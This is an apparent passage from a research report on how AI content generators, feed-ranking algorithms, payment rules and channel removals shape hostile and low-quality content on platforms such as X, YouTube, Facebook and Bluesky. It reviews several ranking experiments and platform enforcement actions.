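A company that has both a generator and a recommender could train the generator to produce whatever the recommender favours. Meta has already done something similar with adverts by training AdLlama on Facebook click data. Meta can also choose what to show people based on what they ask its AI. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, describes a December 2025 change to Facebook's privacy policy that covers people's prompts to Meta's AI and the AI's responses. Someone who often asks the AI for captions about immigration might then see more posts on that subject, and get ideas from them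 for the next caption.

A company's departments don't always work towards the same goal. Kuaishou promoted its AI video tool while its recommender showed the resulting videos far less often than comparable ones. If the company's main goal had been to fill its feed with AI videos, it could have ranked them higher.

OpenAI, by contrast, added a feed to its video generator. The Sora app, launched in September 2025, let people make AI videos and watch other people's. OpenAI promised at the time that it wasn't optimising the feed for time spent and that it wanted people to create videos rather than just watch them. According to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday.

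Sora would have been a useful test of whether a developer can run a popular feed without maximising engagement, but it has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice now at the top of OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Constantin attributes the closure to Sora's heavy use of computing power. 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, a 2026 report by Tencent's technology news service on AI apps that closed, also mentions falling downloads. People may have left because the feed was less compelling, because the novelty wore off, or for some other reason. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that the product could return and notes that xAI and Google continued working on AI video when OpenAI stopped.

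Meta has tried several products of this kind. Vibes applied TikTok's short-video format to AI videos (Dorn, 2025, *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*), though it isn't clear whether it still runs in that form. Meta's newer app, Pocket, lets people describe a small game in words, has AI write the code, and offers a feed of games that others have made (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). Pocket was live across the United States by August (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*).

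Meta and Google describe their feeds only in general terms and haven't published a ranking formula as X has, so outsiders can't check whether Vibes ranks videos differently from Instagram, or whether YouTube's recommender treats videos from Google's own generator the same as other videos.

People also post videos made with one company's tool on another company's platform. Britain Today's tutorial combined products from Google, ByteDance and OpenAI to make posts for Meta's Facebook. ByteDance's CapCut has more than 800 million monthly users, according to 腾讯科技, and turning text into video is one of its most popular features. If ByteDance made CapCut refuse more requests, that would affect what people post on Facebook and YouTube as well as on TikTok. But ByteDance doesn't control what Facebook pays for those posts.

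### Operators with aims of their own

Sometimes neither the developer nor the platform sets the goal. The Russian operators reported to a superior, so they had a reason to make their campaign look successful to that person, whatever its posts earned. A committed activist may also care more about her cause than her view count. Both still need people to see their posts, but they seek engagement only to serve these other goals.

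In 2025, OpenAI banned an operation of Chinese origin that posted on both sides of divisive American issues. *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes its posts on X and Bluesky and its research into American people, movements and online communities. Posting on both sides could have a commercial motive, since the man behind Britain Today also served opposing audiences, but the research into political movements makes influence a more likely goal.

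An operator's response to failure is better evidence of motive. Someone who posts for income will usually change the subject when it stops paying, while someone with a message will more likely keep the subject and change the presentation. The accounts that moved from videos of clouds to racist clips behaved like operators posting for income. The Iranian group looks more like one with a message. Its social media comments on politics got few likes, views or replies, but it could also reach people through articles, and one publication that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

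Changing the recommender reward would affect these operators differently. If hostile posts stopped reaching more people than friendly ones, a commercial page might drop politics and go back to showing glass being cut, while a state operator might put the same message in friendlier posts. Both would then be less hostile, but the state operator would still be running a propaganda campaign.

Changes in developer policy also affect commercial operators, state campaigns and activists differently. A commercial operator with a list of profitable subjects can skip the ones a model refuses. A state campaign is tied to its subject, so it has more reason to look for a way around the refusal, and often the money to do so. An activist who posts truthfully under her own name may not meet a refusal, unless she uses OpenAI's models to mass-produce posts for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure.

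### What each of them decides

For someone who posts for income, developer policy mostly removes options. It prohibits fake quotations, hate speech and, at OpenAI, mass-produced campaign posts, but this works only if the developer detects them and the operator doesn't use another model. The operator still has to choose a subject, a tone and a format. The platform's reward influences those choices most, because a cute animal, a sad pensioner and an angry question about a car park can all comply with the rules but earn very different amounts.

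There is fairly good evidence that rewards can move people between permitted subjects. The Kenyan writers moved towards politics when their site paid them per click, even without today's generative models. These models make drafting easier, so they should make changing subjects easier too. It is reasonable to expect the reward to matter more than developer policy for lawful content, but nobody has made a comparable measurement of developer policy, and its effect may not be small.

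Developers also have an influence that usage policies don't describe. If the owner of the history account asks only for "a strong first line", the model's training affects whether she gets a fond memory or an accusation. She may post the first draft she likes without considering the other version. A developer could make millions of such captions milder without refusing any requests. Operators who study their results would probably notice if the milder captions did worse and ask for sharper ones, but many casual users wouldn't.

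Researchers could make the missing comparison without a joint experiment, because developers and platforms already change their rules separately. Anthropic relaxed its rules on political content, and X changed the weight its ranking gives to replies between friends. Researchers could have collected the same creators' posts before and after each change, but no published study appears to have done this. They would also need to know which model each creator used and whether the creator switched models after a refusal, so they would have to recruit creators willing to share their prompts as well as their posts.

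## Does changing the ranking reduce hostile content and its effects?

Researchers have seldom tracked creators through a change in ranking, but they have run large experiments on people who read the feeds. Depending on the study, they measured how many hostile posts people saw, how they felt about the other party, what opinions they held, or how long they stayed on the platform. A new ranking can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, people may see less abuse and still dislike the other party as much as before.

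### Turning the ranking off

The simplest change is to replace engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues (2023), academics working with Meta, tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They found that Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil content, but more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), people with chronological feeds used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

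Other experiments during that election limited reshared posts, showed people less content from like-minded sources, or removed political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that these changes had no effect on polarisation either.

In most of these studies, polarisation means affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55.

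William Brady and colleagues ran a newer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network where outsiders can build feeds for users. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky around the 2024 election, and tested three feeds over eight weeks. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one was designed to diversify what people saw. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed amplified moral and emotional content. People with the other two feeds saw less contentious content and had a positive experience of the platform, according to Northwestern University (2026).

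The engagement-based feed also made people worse at perceiving social norms. This could affect what they post, because Brady's earlier work found that people express more outrage in networks where it seems normal. A feed with less outrage might therefore lead people to express less of it, even if likes and payments stayed the same.

### Why turning it on had more effect than turning it off

The Meta experiments removed a ranking that people had already been using, sometimes for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of adding one. They ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 on X, where users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Altogether, 4,965 Americans completed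 the study.

The effects are in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Turning the ranking on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%.

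Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect, and a lack of data doesn't explain why. About 3,760 people took part in that comparison, three times as many as in the other, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an equally large shift back.

The more likely explanation is that people followed new accounts. X's ranking showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. Of the people who moved to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts someone follows, so new follows still affect what they see after the ranking is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at what participants' chronological feeds would have contained, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of people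 the experiment had exposed to the ranking.

People who had always used the ranked feed were already following accounts it had helped them find before the study began. They still followed those accounts when the ranking was turned off, which may also be why the Meta experiments found no change in attitudes.

The explanation isn't certain, because people had chosen their own feeds before the experiment. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The data on feeds after the experiment come from only 599 participants.

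Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, not by anger, so their study doesn't show what happened to hostile content. People's feelings about the two parties didn't change. But people kept following the accounts they had followed earlier, which matters for creators. An account that gained followers through rage bait keeps them if the platform later changes its ranking, so it keeps part of its old reward.

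### Moving hostile posts down the feed

A platform could also keep the ranking but move particular posts within it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed, had a language model rate the political posts, and rearranged the feed before the participant saw it.

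The model checked posts for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted only if it expressed at least four of them. Even so, these posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

The study lasted ten days, with no changes for the first three. One experiment then moved the hostile posts far down the feed. A parallel one inserted more of them, chosen to agree with the reader's politics. Each had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished. The table shows differences from those control groups, with feelings on scales from 0 to 100:

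| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | More hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

This is good evidence that hostile posts affect readers, because people were randomly assigned, about three-quarters noticed no change in their experience of X, and the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions. But the increase in warmth was small, and its size is uncertain (2.1, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

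The results also don't show how much exposure has to fall before feelings improve. Cutting hostile posts by 91% changed feelings about as much as increasing them by 23%. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the cut would have had about four times the effect of the increase. The margins of error are wide, so such a difference could have gone undetected. The added posts may also have been unusually effective, because they agreed with the reader's side and the extension placed them where people would see them.

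Piccardi and colleagues describe the effects they found as equal to about three years' change in how Americans feel about the other party. This comparison conveys the size of the effects, but doesn't mean a week of calmer feeds undid three years of political change. The study can't show how long the warmer feelings lasted.

### Five rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge covered more platforms and ran longer. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit alternative rankings, had experts judge them, and tested three entries and two rankings of their own choosing. Their browser extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The main sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

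| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes | Not significant |
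| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added articles on the reader's interests from credible, politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

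Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 points with the 2.1 in the earlier experiment on X, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 is the rise in warmth toward the other party alone, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap, which came partly from people feeling cooler toward their own side. Warmth toward opponents therefore rose by less than 1.5 points.

With ten main outcomes, there is also a fair chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test by luck, and the overall fall in polarisation only just passes. But the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction and agree with the earlier experiment, so a small real effect is more likely than none.

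The ranking that both reduced outrage and promoted constructive posts produced a statistically significant drop in polarisation, while the one that only promoted constructive posts did not. Reducing outrage may therefore have mattered more than promoting constructive posts, but the difference between the two rankings was not itself significant, so the study can't establish this.

Participants also rated their experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. Most of this decline came from two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be depressing, and both rankings added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The ranking that moved toxic posts down didn't significantly worsen people's experiences, which makes it the more promising of the two that reduced polarisation.

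Stray and colleagues haven't yet reported how much hostility people saw, because they left the average toxicity of viewed posts for a companion study. The two rankings that only rearranged posts moved them by about 30% of a batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50. That is a large rearrangement, but it doesn't show how many of the posts people then saw were hostile.

### Requiring approval from both sides

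Ordinary engagement-based ranking can reward a post that one group loves and another hates. Diverse Approval instead ranks posts by how well they would do with the group that likes them less, which could change which posts are rewarded.

For each political or social post, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini predicted how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find it, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post qualified if both predictions were at least 3. Its bridging score was the lower of the two:

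bridging score = the smaller of (Democratic score, Republican score)

Suppose an attack on Republicans scores 5 with Democrats and 2 with Republicans, while a report on a local flood scores 3 with each. Ranking by the average would put the attack first, by 3.5 to 3. Ranking by the lower score would put the flood report first, by 3 to 2, and the attack's score of 2 would also disqualify it. Making the attack more exciting for Democrats wouldn't raise its lower score, so its author would have to make it more acceptable to Republicans.

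X uses a similar principle for Community Notes, the explanations that users add to misleading posts, but it scores the notes using people's actual ratings. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's predictions, which the researchers didn't systematically check. Its replacements also came from a prepared set of sources, such as news outlets, civil society groups and politicians, so the live test can't show how well the method would work on the much larger supply of posts from ordinary creators.

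Another risk is that creators would satisfy both sides by saying very little. Someone could ask a generative model for posts that neither side would object to and publish hundreds of them. These posts would be less hostile than rage bait but might be no better than other AI slop.

### Letting people choose

Another approach is to ask users what they want more of. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) ranked posts by the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used when they found that X tends to promote posts that clash with users' values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Users weight each value from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more), and the system adds up the weighted ratings to score each post, much as X does with predicted reactions.

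Ranking posts by the values they express can still favor hostile ones. If someone gives tradition a weight of 1, a friendly post about a village festival might score 4 for tradition, while a post blaming immigrants for ruining the festival might score 6 and appear above it.

Adding a weight of 1 for tolerance might not solve this, because the system gives a post 0 for tolerance whether it attacks tolerance or has nothing to do with it. If the festival post doesn't mention outsiders, both posts get 0, and the hostile one still leads by 6 to 4.

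Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise feeds arranged this way. In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed and had to pick the one with more of a value they held. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. As they combined more values, the feeds became harder to recognise.

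The new feeds ranked posts very differently from X's, with an average rank correlation of only 0.06, where 0 means no relationship. But participants viewed them briefly on a test site, and the researchers didn't measure hostility, attitudes toward the other party or time spent. Epstein, who also worked on this study, told 404 Media that such rankings could create "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that match values they already hold.

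A button for "more like this" or "less like this" would be simpler to use than 19 sliders. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' stated preferences, which gives some idea of what such a button would do. The feed was less hostile overall but kept posts attacking the other side, though they never ran it live.

Since August, X has repeatedly increased the penalty tied to its "not interested" button, but it hasn't published how this affected hostile posts. The model can learn from the button only if people press it often enough, so making the button more visible might reduce hostile posts more than increasing the penalty would.

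Mick found an unused option in X's code. If X switched it on, strangers' posts with more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or with unusually many link clicks, would lose 70% of their score. X calls this signal "negativity". But people also repost appeals for missing children and warnings about storms, so the rule could demote useful posts along with hostile ones.

### Tests without a live feed

Live experiments take months and need willing participants, so researchers also test rankings in artificial settings. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a controlled online experiment with Americans, in which Jason Burton and colleagues tested different ways of selecting content. The choice of algorithm affected how accurate and how polarised participants' beliefs were. However, participants weren't using their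 own feeds, with friends and accounts they knew.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, used no human participants. In this November 2026 study, GPT-4o mini played 13,835 users, each with an age, a sex and a level of education. Over 20 rounds, each simulated user received 40 real posts from X and decided what to like, repost or comment on and whom to follow. The researchers compared ways of increasing attention to reliable news:

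| Change to the feed | Share of simulated reactions that went to news |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added, shown as if celebrities had posted them | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added at or near the top | 40.8% |

In the simulation, the position of news posts affected reactions far more than their number. With two news posts added, simulated users reacted to news about 0.227 times per round, and moving those posts to the top raised this to 1.618, about sevenfold. People are unlikely to respond so strongly. The model processed each feed all at once and may give extra weight to whatever comes first. The effect of adding news agreed reasonably well with an experiment on people, but the researchers had no such check for moving it to the top. The result may still be useful for designing a live test.

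The study also excluded simulated users who never reacted to anything, although many real users scroll without reacting. It measured engagement with news, so it doesn't show whether moving hostile posts down would make anyone less hostile.

### X's change to replies

In July 2026, X's ranking began giving more weight to predicted replies to posts by friends, meaning people who follow each other. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, says this "15x boost" cut rage bait about tenfold. In the August code, however, the increase is only fourfold. Bier may have meant the 15 points that X added to the reply weight, or X may have used a different version at first.

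When X announced the change, it gave a different reason for it. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, Bier called it a "small tweak" to make friends more visible, because reply sections had come to feel like a battleground with strangers. The claim about rage bait came in August, in response to the study by Epstein and colleagues.

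Boosting friends' posts would reduce rage bait mainly by displacing it, since the change doesn't lower the scores of strangers' posts. If ten of the 35 posts in someone's feed were rage bait from strangers, friends' posts would have to replace nine of them for a tenfold reduction. That could happen for someone with many active friends on X, but someone with no mutual follows would see no direct change. Over time, people who saw less rage bait might also reply to it less, which would lower X's predictions of their replies and further reduce the rage bait in their feeds.

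No one outside X seems to have measured the fall. Engadget's reporter wrote that their own feed suggested otherwise, but one person's feed is weak evidence too. For others to check the claim, X would need to publish its definition of rage bait and how many such posts people saw before and after July, preferably with the same counts for users who didn't get the change.

### What creators did, and what it costs the platform

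The live experiments reveal little about whether a different ranking would change what people make:

| Study | Setting | Evidence about what people posted |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Live feeds on X | None reported; tracked which accounts people followed |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Live feeds on X | No significant change in the number of posts and replies |
| Stray and colleagues | Live feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X | Collected 1.2 million posts and comments; toxicity results left for a companion study |
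| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Test site using people's own feeds | None |
| Li, Wertz and colleagues | Simulated users | None from real people |

Even the companion study will mainly show how readers respond to a different feed, rather than how creators respond to a different reward. It is still useful to know whether people who see less abuse also write less of it, and the experiment in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* found that toxic sharing fell.

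These experiments couldn't noticeably change a creator's reward. If a creator's posts reach 100,000 people and the ten who are in an experiment stop seeing them, she loses 0.01% of her reach and has no reason to change anything. The same problem limits the comparison of Kuaishou's two ranking systems. It slightly changed how many AI videos viewers saw, but it didn't change which system each creator faced.

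To measure whether a new ranking changes what creators post, a platform would have to randomise creators instead of readers. It could apply the new ranking to every post by half of the creators, for all readers, and keep the old ranking for the other half. Twitter used the same basic design when it boosted the tweets of a third of the users in its 2021 experiment. Researchers would then compare how hostile the two groups' new posts were over several months. The result might understate the effect, because creators copy each other across the two groups.

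Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to do more than their experiment did, partly because creators would adjust. They cite a study by Garz and Szucs (2023) of the supply of political news on Facebook as evidence that creators respond to algorithms. This expectation is reasonable and fits the Kenyan writers' response to a new contract, but nobody has measured how large the adjustment would be for hostile posts. Creators could also adjust in the wrong way, by learning to make posts that a language model wrongly classifies as compassionate.

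The effect on platforms is somewhat clearer, at least for time spent. Stray and colleagues found that changing the ranking reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Their paper's subtitle describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is true of X but slightly overstated for the other two. The rise on X suggests that its existing ranking wasn't keeping people on the platform as long as it could.

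Diverse Approval was the only ranking that significantly reduced time spent on X, and it had no significant effect on time spent on Facebook or Reddit. A ranking that doesn't reduce time spent on one platform may therefore still reduce it on another.

These times cover only desktop use, because the extension couldn't change phone apps. Someone who found their desktop feed dull might have opened the app instead, in which case the platform's total loss was smaller than its desktop loss. If the platform also changed the ranking in its app, where people spend most of their time, the losses or gains could be much larger.

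In the earlier experiment on X, moving hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But people whose feeds were changed liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. Those gaps could be chance, but if they were real, they would mean 16% fewer likes and 38% fewer reposts per post viewed. With 727 participants, the experiment was too small to rule out a drop in engagement that would matter to a company that makes money from billions of posts.

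None of these studies reports revenue. Stray and colleagues left advertisements in their original positions, so they didn't test whether advertisers would pay more to appear beside calmer posts. Burton suggests that platforms may avoid alternative rankings that threaten their business, and that regulation may be necessary. A platform could find out what a change would cost by testing it on a small share of its users, but it has little reason to publish the results.

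## Do payment rules, labels and account removals change what AI creators make?

Without changing its ranking, a platform can act against AI content by refusing to pay for it, removing the accounts that post it, or labelling it. Withholding payment and removing accounts both cut what a creator can earn. A label just gives viewers information, so it affects the creator only if they react differently.

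### What the payment rules cover

YouTube has the most detailed payment rules for AI content. Creators can share in its advertising revenue only as members of its Partner Program, and reviewers judge each channel as a whole. They can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on the newest and most-viewed ones. In July 2026, YouTube reworded its help page on these rules, which now names three kinds of content that can cost a channel its income:

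- generic or repetitive videos, such as a series that puts the same characters in the same situation over and over with the same outcome
- "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, which include emotionally manipulative formulas, animals in exaggerated distress, and realistic images of a fake disaster or celebrity death
- AI-generated people who pose as human experts and give advice on topics such as health, law, money or politics

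YouTube says its rules haven't changed, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). But in June, the page's section on "inauthentic content" covered only mass-produced and repetitive videos and didn't mention emotional manipulation or AI experts. Reviewers may already have been applying those standards, but creators couldn't have learned of them from that section.

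Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, says two of the three categories of content also apply to videos made without AI (Net Influencer, *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*). The Desk reports that he is trying to separate people who use AI to improve original work from those who use automated tools to produce similar videos for advertising money (*YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos*, 2026).

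None of the three categories covers hostility. Separate YouTube guidelines restrict adverts on hateful videos, but a channel could report a different crime by an immigrant every day and comply with all three, as long as each video had its own story and commentary. Language models make that variety easy to produce. A rule against repetition may therefore lead operators to vary their stories without making them less hostile.

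Other platforms' rules target different behavior. In July 2025, Facebook announced that it would temporarily stop paying accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's material and would show their posts to fewer people. TikTok pays only for original videos and separately requires creators to label realistic AI scenes. Under a rule X introduced in March 2026, creators who post an AI video of armed conflict without disclosing that it is AI-made lose their revenue share for 90 days, and those who do it again lose it permanently. 404 Media (2026) points out that they can still post the videos.

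Some music services penalize AI use itself. TIDAL pays no royalties on AI tracks, and Spotify has said it will exclude AI artists from its recommendations, according to Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*.

| Payment rule | Repetition or copying | Falsehood | AI use | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, repetitive content | Yes | No | No | No |
| YouTube, off-putting content | Partly | Some realistic fakes | No | Only if it relies on shock or manipulation |
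| YouTube, AI personas | No | Fake experts | Yes | No |
| Facebook, unoriginal content | Yes | No | No | No |
| X, war videos | No | No | If undisclosed | No |
| TIDAL, AI tracks | No | No | Yes | No |

X's rule still lets creators earn money from some false posts. They can post an invented missile strike if they label it as AI, or real footage from an older war with a false caption.

### What happens when the money stops

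No one appears to have published a study of what AI creators do after they lose their payments. YouTubers who lost advertising in 2017 uploaded about 10% less, but they made their videos without today's generative models. AI creators who are interested in their subject only for the money might quit, but each AI video costs so little to make that even a small income from elsewhere could make it worth continuing.

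Many AI creators don't depend on platform payments. Only 13% of the AI posts that Stanusch and colleagues followed on TikTok qualified for the platform's payment scheme, and some operators earned money from advertising or courses for beginners. Videos that YouTube bars from payment can stay online, as Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* notes, so they can still bring in sales and followers.

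The YouTube channels Screen Culture and KH Studio made fake film trailers by mixing clips from real trailers with AI-generated scenes. Hollywood studios collected advertising money from these videos instead of having them taken down, which gave the studios a reason to leave them up (Tubefilter, 2025). In 2025, YouTube cut off the channels' own advertising income. The channels responded by marking trailers as fan-made or "concept" versions in their titles, and YouTube restored the income, but the markings later disappeared. YouTube terminated both channels in December 2025, when they had more than a billion views between them, according to Landymore in *YouTube Now Shutting Down Channels Posting AI Slop*.

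X's penalty for fake war videos may be too weak to deter people if X seldom catches them. Suppose an account earns $100 a month, and a fake video would bring in an extra $50. A 90-day suspension would cost about $300, so posting the video pays off if the chance of a suspension is below one in six. For an account that earns $1,000 a month, the chance would have to be below one in 60. The penalty therefore deters established creators more than newcomers, who have little income to lose.

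X finds violations through Community Notes or traces of AI in a file's metadata, according to The Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage?*. Volunteers need time to write and rate a note, and people can remove metadata before they post. AI videos of captured American soldiers and burning embassies were still circulating on X a week after it announced the rule, according to LexisNexis' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. The rule might still have reduced the number of such videos, and a week is a short time to judge it by.

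Payment rules can also hurt people who don't run AI content operations. In September 2026, people who film the police said YouTube had suddenly stopped paying them (Graham and Janis, 2026, *Why is YouTube demonetizing so many cop watchers?*). Their channels had from thousands to more than a million subscribers. Their complaints don't prove that the rules on repetition were the cause, but such a channel might look repetitive to a reviewer because every video shows an encounter with an officer. Creators have 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days, according to Net Influencer. YouTube can also withhold money they have already earned.

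YouTube will double its entry thresholds for the Partner Program from February 2027, according to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Monetization Policy Changes 2026* (2026). The higher thresholds may discourage some bulk production, because an operator with 50 small channels has to reach the minimum on each. They will also delay payment for beginners who make everything themselves, and they won't stop anyone whose channel grows quickly on rage bait.

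In the Creative Bloq article, Tom May argues that YouTube has less reason than music services to act. A music service divides a pool of subscription money among artists, so an AI track takes income from everyone else, while an extra YouTube video creates another place for adverts. This reasonably describes YouTube's long videos, but creators of short videos are also paid from a shared pool, so bulk AI shorts take money from other creators.

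### Removed channels and their replacements

In January 2026, YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). The number comes from Kapwing, which had listed the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers and later found 16 of them gone or empty. Net Influencer reports that 11 had disappeared and five still existed but had no videos. The owners of those five may have deleted the videos themselves, so YouTube may have terminated only 11 channels. YouTube linked the removals to its rules on spam and deception, according to Creator Handbook.

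Kapwing estimated that the 16 channels together earned $9.8 million a year. The estimate uses the midpoints of earnings ranges guessed by a statistics site, so it could be far off. Kapwing also estimated that an Indian channel called Bandar Apna Dost earned about $4.25 million, 43% as much as the 16 combined. That channel still had more than 400 videos online after the removals, according to Palazon's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*.

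Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report far larger removals in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*. They say an automated system terminated 130,000 channels in six months on "a major Online Video Platform". The platform is presumably YouTube, although Google hasn't confirmed this, according to Outlook Respawn.

The system looks for groups of channels that seem to have the same operator. The 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 groups, so the average group was small, with 2.6 channels. A longer version of the paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, explains the steps:

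1. One program groups channels that share technical signals or unusual behaviour, such as uploading in the same patterns.
2. Another checks whether a group's videos look AI-made and similar to one another.
3. A language model reads summaries of the videos, along with details such as how fast each channel publishes, and scores the channel.
4. The system acts automatically on channels with high scores, clears those with low ones, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

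This approach should work better than checking one video at a time, because an operator can easily vary the videos but has more trouble hiding that the same software uploads all of them. It mainly targets scams, impersonation, gore and sexual material. A single channel that publishes original rage bait wouldn't fit the pattern.

Whether these removals reduce the supply of AI content depends on how many operators return, and nobody seems to have published that number. Mathur and colleagues write that operators keep changing their videos to stay just below the thresholds. Operators also use open-source generators that don't add a watermark.

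The best evidence on whether new AI channels replace those that disappear comes from DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), which tracked 26 channels posting AI news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts. During the study, some channels disappeared and others with the same signs of AI production appeared. The new channels could belong to the same operators or to others using similar tools. By 23 March, 23 of the 26 tracked channels were still active. The total of nearly two billion views may overstate the reach of the AI videos, because over a billion came from one channel and some accounts are years older than the AI operation.

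*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X that were active among Japanese users. X had suspended 96.8% of them by the time the researchers checked, but the accounts had already posted, and new ones are probably cheap to make, given how many there were. Only 0.038% of their posts made political claims. One of two surges in their activity coincided with a change in X's payment rules, so the operators may have been responding to pay, but the other surge did not coincide with such a change. The study describes crude automation rather than sophisticated AI, so its results may not apply to operators who use better tools.

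Removals often come after many people have watched a video. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) found that AI news videos aimed at Canadians had more than five million views before YouTube took them down. California Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Semafor that it had worked with YouTube, through a programme that detects unauthorised use of someone's face, to identify more than 700 accounts that have since been removed. Yet in August, The Next Web's *AI slop has found politics* (2026) described a wave of channels with invented stories about economic collapse in Democratic-run states.

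Some operators avoid AI detection by paying people to appear on camera. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators", actors who pose as independent commentators while reading partisan scripts apparently written by AI. One of their videos, about New York's mayor, got more than 474,000 views. By the day after the story appeared, YouTube had removed 20 channels for spam, including all 13 that reporters had named, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026).

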